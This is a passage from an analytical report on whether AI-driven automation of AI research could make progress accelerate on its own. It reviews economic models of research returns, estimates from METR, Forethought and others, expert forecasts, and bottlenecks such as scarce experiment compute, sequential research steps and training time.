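New training methods could have caused the faster pace, as nostalgebraist's comparison of companies suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic credited human research for the upward bend in its index, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It described AI's effect as well short of a doubling. METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it judges that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its reasons for that judgment are redacted.

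Experiment compute is a more serious alternative, because METR ruled out only faster growth in the compute used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute, since otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. If labour and experiment compute both increase by a factor of K, Cotra's formula gives

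K^(1/2) × K^(1/2) = K.

Researchers would then need to work only 2 to 3 times as fast to produce the same acceleration, instead of 4 to 9 times.

Tadepalli uses a similar formula from Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' productivity grew. Because chips are scarce and customers compete for the same computers, it probably could not expand them quite that fast, which would raise AI's share.

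Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But the extra progress required both chips and better software, so a company that couldn't get the chips would have sped up less. Knowing how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute grew would help determine how much less, but Anthropic has not published those figures.

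## Could AI-driven research sustain its own acceleration?

AI-driven research could sustain its own acceleration, but the most careful estimate so far, from September 2026, suggests that it was not yet doing so. This depends on whether each improvement in algorithms adds enough AI research to produce the next improvement, which is harder to find. Estimates are so close to the threshold for sustained acceleration that modest changes in the data reverse the answer. Even below that threshold, AI-driven research could make algorithms a thousand times as efficient within a few years.

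### How the loop works

Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a model or train a more capable one. More copies or better models then do more research and find further improvements. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR points out that some use the term for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

The AI workforce could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an AI as good as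 an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

AI is still far from doing all the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Other technologies also help to improve themselves. Faster chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. But people still do much of that work, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all of the research behind its successors. Acceleration could then sustain itself, with progress continuing to speed up even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more chips. Whether this happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

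### The condition under full automation

The condition is easiest to derive when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort R is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, because doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. Replacing R with A in the Jones law gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate,

cA^(λ−β).

As efficiency rises, its growth rate rises if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and progress stays exponential. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

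Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes four months. The table shows what happens for three values of r.

| r | β | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 10 months | 67 months | 189 months |

A loop can be too weak to sustain acceleration and still greatly change the next few years. With r at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, yet ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, take less than six years. A fixed team of people, with the same β and the same four months for the first doubling, would need 88 years.

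The difference between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 matters more for the second ten doublings, which take almost 16 years at r = 0.8 and 15 months at r = 1.2. But twenty doublings would raise efficiency to a million times its starting level, and a fixed set of chips might reach its limit before then.

### How fast and how far

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 37 months and 20 doublings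 of efficiency to become ten times as fast.

The starting pace matters even more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes about as long as recent ones, but automation could itself cause a large jump in research effort. If AI increased effort 100-fold overnight, progress would be almost 16 times as fast with λ at 0.6. All the times in the table would shrink by the same factor, and the loop with r at 0.8 would complete ten doublings in about four months. This probably overstates the effect, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, so the equations may not hold for a workforce that large.

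Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.2 also has an absurd consequence, because the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 60 months. Ord describes an early version of this idea by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after. If this pattern continues, computer speed becomes infinite four years after the start.

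Ord argues that whether efficiency could become infinite in a finite time depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to design and train a new model and put it to work on the next one. If that always takes at least a month, at most 60 generations fit into 60 months, and efficiency stays finite however much each generation adds. Progress can still be faster than exponential. For example, growth could be 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, but that pattern would never produce an infinite value, however long it continued.

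Ord expects self-sustaining acceleration, if it began, to be temporary. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced human work and shortened the loop, continue at a much faster but roughly exponential rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling.

### The condition when people still do some of the work

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that doesn't require full automation. Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases AI capability by v%, and that a 1% rise in capability increases research effort by u%. A 1% rise in efficiency then increases effort by uv%, which increases the proportional growth rate of efficiency by λuv%. But the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Progress therefore speeds up if λuv is greater than β, or

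r × u × v > 1.

The three elasticities are the return to research (r), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. In the simplest case of full automation, the product of the last two, uv, equals 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, based on a rough estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. To find v, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and compare models trained with different amounts of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect on capability as more compute. On that basis, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

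For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Past gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productively employed with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as the total productivity gain across those 16 points, which gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, the loop is a little under 60% as strong as it needs to be. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes work with Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, whose score they use.

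But the answer depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the top of Forethought's range for research with fixed compute, each ECI point would need to raise effort by only about 8%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If r were 0.5, the bottom of that range, each point would need to raise effort by about 31%. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists who worked on the calibration, call it very loose and a first draft, and say that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

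### Later reports of uplift

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, and Cotra separately estimated a speedup of about 10 times. The matching ECI gap is approximate because staff were using an unreleased model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the following month, scored 174, while the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 scores 130 by definition. If AI gave researchers no speedup in 2024 and a tenfold speedup 44 points later, each point made them about 5% faster, which is less than the earlier 9%.

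The condition depends on the gain from the next ECI point, which could be higher than this average if gains have risen recently. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% requirement if it took about seven ECI points or fewer. If it took ten points, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, each point would have added about 12%. But these figures describe human labour, which is only part of research effort. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, effort rises only with the square root of labour, and the 12% gain per point falls to about 6%.

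Another way to estimate u is from spending, which doesn't rely on what researchers say about themselves. If a company divides its budget well, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one ECI point measured in extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that value at about 0.15 to 0.3, meaning one more point is worth roughly as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If r is 1, meeting the condition would require spending between half and all of the research budget on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend less on this than on either staff or experiments.

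This method also suggests that full automation would make a large difference. If running AI were the only research expense, u times v would be between about 1 and 2, so research effort would rise at least about as fast as efficiency. The estimates date from 2023, when models were much weaker, so they only mildly support the assumption behind the simplest case.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

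Adding AI systems doesn't help with research tasks that AI can't do, so Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform) and efficiency (how much research a given number of chips can do on those tasks). Self-sustaining acceleration requires each to improve fast enough, regardless of how fast the other improves.

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people still do the remaining 10%. If research needs fixed proportions of every task, even unlimited AI labour can increase output only tenfold, because people can at most spend all their time on the remaining tasks. If the tasks can partly replace one another, to the degree Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about 370-fold. In either case, efficiency gains alone eventually reach the limit.

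Capability gains alone also fail to sustain acceleration. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but needs just as much compute to run, the same chips must be spread across more tasks. The total amount of AI labour stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find.

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines estimates of how quickly models need less compute for the same performance, giving half of the weight to the cost of running models instead of training them. The result is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates:

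0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07,

where 0.92 and 0.86 are the continuous growth rates. Because this is barely above 1, each doubling of research produces only slightly more than a doubling of AI labour.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon lets it do a larger share of research. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and counts only that share, since faster growth in compute can't contribute when the number of chips is fixed. The return on capability comes to 3.45, well above the required 1.

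Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

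The capability estimate is uncertain. Tadepalli bases the rate of automation on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of more than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4. He also assumes, unrealistically, that AI can do every task up to its time horizon.

Efficiency is the more serious problem. If Tadepalli counted experiment compute as research effort, as he does at the upper end of his range, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. One of the four estimates he combines covers only innovations that help equally at every scale. Those innovations made training about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Used alone, this estimate would give a return of 0.1, and it is arguably the most relevant of the four if training runs stop growing.

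Other omissions make the estimate too low. In Tadepalli's model, AI that becomes far better than people at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, while about half of Tadepalli's simulations show acceleration. The results are compatible because they describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from how much AI helps researchers now. Tadepalli estimates what would eventually happen if capability and efficiency continued to respond to research as they have in the past.

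Suppose r is 1.07. If doubling efficiency now increases research effort by only about 40%, because people and experiments still limit the work, then u times v is about 0.5 and the loop is about half as strong as it must be for progress to accelerate. If AI later does nearly all the research and effort doubles along with efficiency, the loop's strength rises to 1.07 and progress begins to accelerate, even though r hasn't changed.

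The papers also use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues avoid specifying how people, AI and experiments combine, but they need to know how much each gain in capability adds to research, which almost nobody has measured. Tadepalli replaces that number with assumptions about research tasks, so he can use longer historical records. Both papers estimate a return to research close to 1, partly by coincidence. If Tadepalli's calculation used Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year, his efficiency return would fall to 0.84.

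### Acceleration with more chips or more companies

These conditions assume a fixed number of chips, but better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this strengthens the loop. If software alone supplied 0.56 of the required strength, feedback through revenue and compute would need to supply at least the other 0.44. Progress could then accelerate without being self-sustaining in the strict sense, but it would do so more slowly, because building data centres takes longer than changing software.

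Companies can also strengthen the loop for one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of further improvement for every unit they start with. Secrecy among the leading developers weakens this effect.

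Burtsev also explains why the speed of progress is a poor test of whether it sustains itself. A company can progress quickly by spending more on research, even if the effect of each improvement fades in later generations of models. A self-sustaining loop can also start too slowly to notice. If each generation takes six months and passes on 1.2 times the gain of the one before, the gain takes almost two years to double.

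METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore good evidence that AI helps research, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. To show that, researchers would have to measure how much each new model raises research effort and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

### What forecasters expect

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought made one of the most detailed forecasts of what would happen after full automation. According to Tadepalli, their central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2025 they thought it about 60% likely that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The initial jump in research effort is important to such forecasts because, in the example with r at 1.2, the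 feedback alone only doubles the pace over ten doublings of efficiency.

Forecasters now expect AI research to be automated much sooner than they once did. In its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. This estimate is reasonable evidence that automation is advancing, but reaching superhuman ability so soon afterwards also requires the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to stay strong as AI replaces human researchers.

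Other forecasts are less directly comparable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030, after a year and a half of arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was seeking a stock-market valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such financial interests are a reason for caution about industry forecasts, though independent forecasters have also expected rapid progress.

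Respondents to METR's August 2025 survey were more doubtful, with experts giving a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 and forecasters with strong track records giving 8%. These forecasts predate METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, so the same people might well give higher figures now.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the best-quantified sceptical case. In Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calculation implies that the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Different views of how much AI helps can explain the gap. With r at 1, Naam's range corresponds to a total gain in research effort of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 ECI points, instead of four times.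 This is close to the lower end of what technical workers told METR about the value of their work.

Naam also argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. This is a strong point, because AI would have to make up for any slowdown in hiring and chip purchases before it could accelerate progress. His claim that the data show no sign of runaway acceleration is harder to assess, because he made it in September 2026, before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, which is evidence of acceleration but not of runaway acceleration.

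*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Both Lambert and Naam still expect progress to continue. Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress, and Naam expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. A thousandfold gain in efficiency within six years, as in the example with r at 0.8, would fit that expectation without self-sustaining acceleration.

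## What could stall the feedback between AI and AI research?

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most serious threat to the feedback loop, but the only direct estimates of how strong this constraint is contradict each other. Other possible bottlenecks include research steps that have to happen in order, tasks that AI does poorly, methods that help only in larger training runs, and the months it takes to train each new model. With a fixed stock of chips, some of these could prevent self-sustaining acceleration, while others would only slow it down.

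### Too few chips for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a huge AI workforce could produce far more ideas than it has the chips to test. How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace testing. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if it doesn't. Trucks and drivers are complements, because a company with ten trucks gains little from a thousand drivers.

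Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research. If experiment compute E and research labour L have equal weights, research effort is

R = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2EL/(E + L). With E fixed at 1, research effort is 2L/(1 + L), which is 1 when L is 1 and approaches 2 as L grows, so adding labour can at most double research effort. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises for other values.

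| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips unless ideas get easier to find over time. If ideas did get easier to find, human research alone would already accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, self-sustaining acceleration requires the return to research, r, to be above 2 rather than above 1.

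Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per researcher when this happens. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per researcher, an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

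The result reverses if progress depends on experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of each of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

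Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on experiments. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

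Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps only if researchers can keep learning from small experiments, because a full-sized one takes as much computing as a full-sized training run, however efficient the algorithms become. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and may find better ways to do so. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run 1,000 times as many. But this would be a one-time gain unless researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

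The feedback may stall on some problems and not others. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that AI can't speed up innovation if good ideas are scattered at random, because only testing will find them. If good ideas follow a pattern, an AI that learns the pattern can skip many of the tests.

Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. But questions about doubling may not be very informative, because few managers could reliably judge the difference between high and low values of σ. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if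 σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A tenfold increase would separate the two cases much more clearly.

Until such data exist, forecasts that leave out experiment compute probably overstate the likelihood of acceleration. Tadepalli acknowledges this omission in the model whose simulations showed acceleration about half the time.

### Research that has to happen in order

More chips would not remove every limit, because some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

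The Jones law doesn't limit how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers always make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better ways to divide and coordinate work raise this ceiling. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project.

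Adding chips and researchers can speed up AI research only up to a point, partly because a training run is a long sequence of calculations. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but many of the calculations within each run have to wait for earlier ones. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

The effect on the loop depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by p%. On fixed chips, the same gain increases the AI workforce by 1%, so if p is below 1, the workforce eventually reaches the ceiling. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then changes from r > 1 to

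r × p > 1.

With r at 1.2, progress still accelerates if p is 0.9, though more slowly. If p is 0.7, progress slows down.

Nobody has measured p. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once. But copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

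Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more stops helping. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he considers forecasts of its timing incomplete without this measurement.

### Tasks that AI does poorly

A single task that AI can't do may hold up all the others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the strictest case, every project needs every task. If AI does a share s of the work m times as fast as people, a project takes

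(1 − s) + s/m

of its former time. When AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, projects finish 5.3 times as fast, about halfway to the tenfold limit for infinitely fast AI. Halving the remaining human work, from 10% to 5%, would double that limit to twentyfold.

People most often expect research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing, to remain a human task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of it called TASTE, with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

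With so few pairs, luck alone could easily move a score by ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The 17-point gap between the model and people is harder to explain by luck. But TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) judged more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals against what researchers did next. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature of four research areas up to 2025, and the study compared them with papers from 2026. The models took up the same general tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were generally not good ideas that people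 had missed.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted the success of research ideas better than experts did in some situations. They also cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, which found that explosive growth is possible even if some tasks aren't automated, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. There are no good data on which tasks will stay difficult or for how long.

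Poor judgement also makes a shortage of chips worse. Suppose one idea in ten works. A researcher who could always recognise the idea that works would need one experiment per success, while a researcher with no judgement would need ten on average. A company with plenty of chips could tolerate poor judgement, but an AI workforce limited to a fixed number of chips could not run so many failed experiments.

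### Methods that need larger training runs

Some of the most important algorithms help more in larger training runs, so their past benefits may overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple models. In the usual one, capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so better algorithms always help. In a deliberately extreme alternative,

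C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T stays at 100. As A rises from 1 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Any further improvement in algorithms is then useless until training runs grow.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because training runs were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as many academic researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

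Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale-dependence weakens the feedback loop but expects the effect to be small. Growth in compute inflates an estimate of r only if it happens after an algorithm is discovered and before its benefit is measured. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

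He explains the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test its 2026 algorithms with 10²⁵ calculations. If they match the 2025 algorithms running with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the real gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

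Even a correction of this size could matter, because estimates of r are close to 1. The return to research depends on the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so r would fall by 24%, for example from 1.2 to 0.91. If the company measured its progress every three months and its discoveries were spread evenly over the year, r would fall by only about 7%, to 1.11.

Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for frequent measurements inside companies, but less convincing for published estimates that cover a decade of rapidly growing compute, including the one Cunningham and colleagues use. Companies could settle the question by retesting their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, and Davidson urges them to publish the results.

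### Components that stop improving

AI may also speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if that process became free, the total would still be 50. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues,

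1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. At first, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After A₂ has risen tenfold, another 1% adds only about 0.09%.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress may accelerate for a while, then slow down unless AI also begins to improve the other process. A low ceiling on the process AI is improving has a similar effect. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

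They expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. The doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a temporary gain of this kind, although METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would end it within a year.

### Running out of easy improvements

AI can also run out of improvements that are within its ability. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. If x is spending on people, y is spending on agents and h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

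h e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) e^(−ax),

where a and b are the rates at which people and agents find apples.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that a is 1 when spending is in millions of dollars. The table shows the share of apples left.

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
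| $0.2 million | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| $0.5 million | 45% | 61% | 43% |
| $1 million | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| $2 million | 40% | 14% | 10% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them at about $900,000 of spending. The best plan is to spend about $360,000 on agents and everything after that on people. The agents' early work remains useful, but after the switch, each dollar achieves the same proportion of the remaining progress as it would have without them. Each new generation of agents therefore produces a one-time jump, not a lasting acceleration, though frequent model releases could make these jumps look like smooth progress.

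Early evidence fits this pattern. In March 2026, Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of about 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements credited to AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, an optimiser people developed during the competition, saved 21%. METR later found that agents working on the speedrun made cheap progress at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress at around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed.

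These results come from AI models released before autumn 2026, and under the apple-picking model, better agents will make harder discoveries. Whether the loop can sustain itself then depends on how many discoveries are just beyond the agents' current ability. If there are many, making them will improve the next generation of agents enough to reach even more. Otherwise, progress will depend on people again until they have made enough difficult discoveries to bring the next ones within the agents' reach.

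Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, which could also speed up work on the higher branches. It is therefore better at explaining why autonomous agents stall than at predicting total progress.

### Training each new model

Many improvements, such as a new model design, benefit only models trained with them from the start. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation needs nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, which is only about three times as fast. Even instant research would make the cycle only four times as fast.

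Forethought also expects better algorithms to shorten training runs. This is possible, but a company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a run and to make the model more capable. Suppose that each generation brings a fourfold gain in efficiency. A company that keeps its runs at three months raises effective compute 256-fold in four runs, or a year of training. If it instead makes each run half as long as the one before, it needs eight runs, but these take only about three months in total.

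But the faster schedule requires a 65,536-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency instead of a 256-fold one, and researchers would have to deliver each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took. The eighth run would take about eight hours, which leaves little time to test the model before it starts work on the next one.

Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Forethought reports that a single such technique is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute for a particular type of task. Ord doubts that these techniques alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. An agent can redesign the software around itself within seconds, but the gains will probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He suggests requiring leading developers to report how long their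 training cycles take, to help outsiders judge how fast the feedback loop can run.

### Which bottlenecks stop acceleration and which delay it

A permanent cap on research effort would stop self-sustaining acceleration. Under the Jones law, if effort can never exceed N times its starting level, progress returns to its original pace by the time efficiency has risen N^r-fold. If r is 1, efficiency can double once before this happens when N is 2, and four times when N is 16. Experiment compute imposes such a cap if it is a strong complement to labour. Any essential task that AI never learns also imposes one. Scale-dependence could stop acceleration too, but only if researchers found too few good methods for training runs of a fixed size.

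At first, the need to retrain models only delays acceleration, but if training cycles reach a minimum length, growth may settle at a fast exponential rate, as Ord expects. Limits on how much research can be done in parallel will stop the feedback loop unless better coordination raises them quickly enough, in which case they only slow it. Components that stop improving and a shortage of easy improvements end a burst of progress, but a later model that can work on the harder problems could start another.

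More chips would loosen the limits from experiment compute and scale-dependence. Progress would then depend partly on how fast companies could build data centres, as it does today. AI could keep improving even if the software loop never sustained itself.

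## Do more capable models have to transform the economy?

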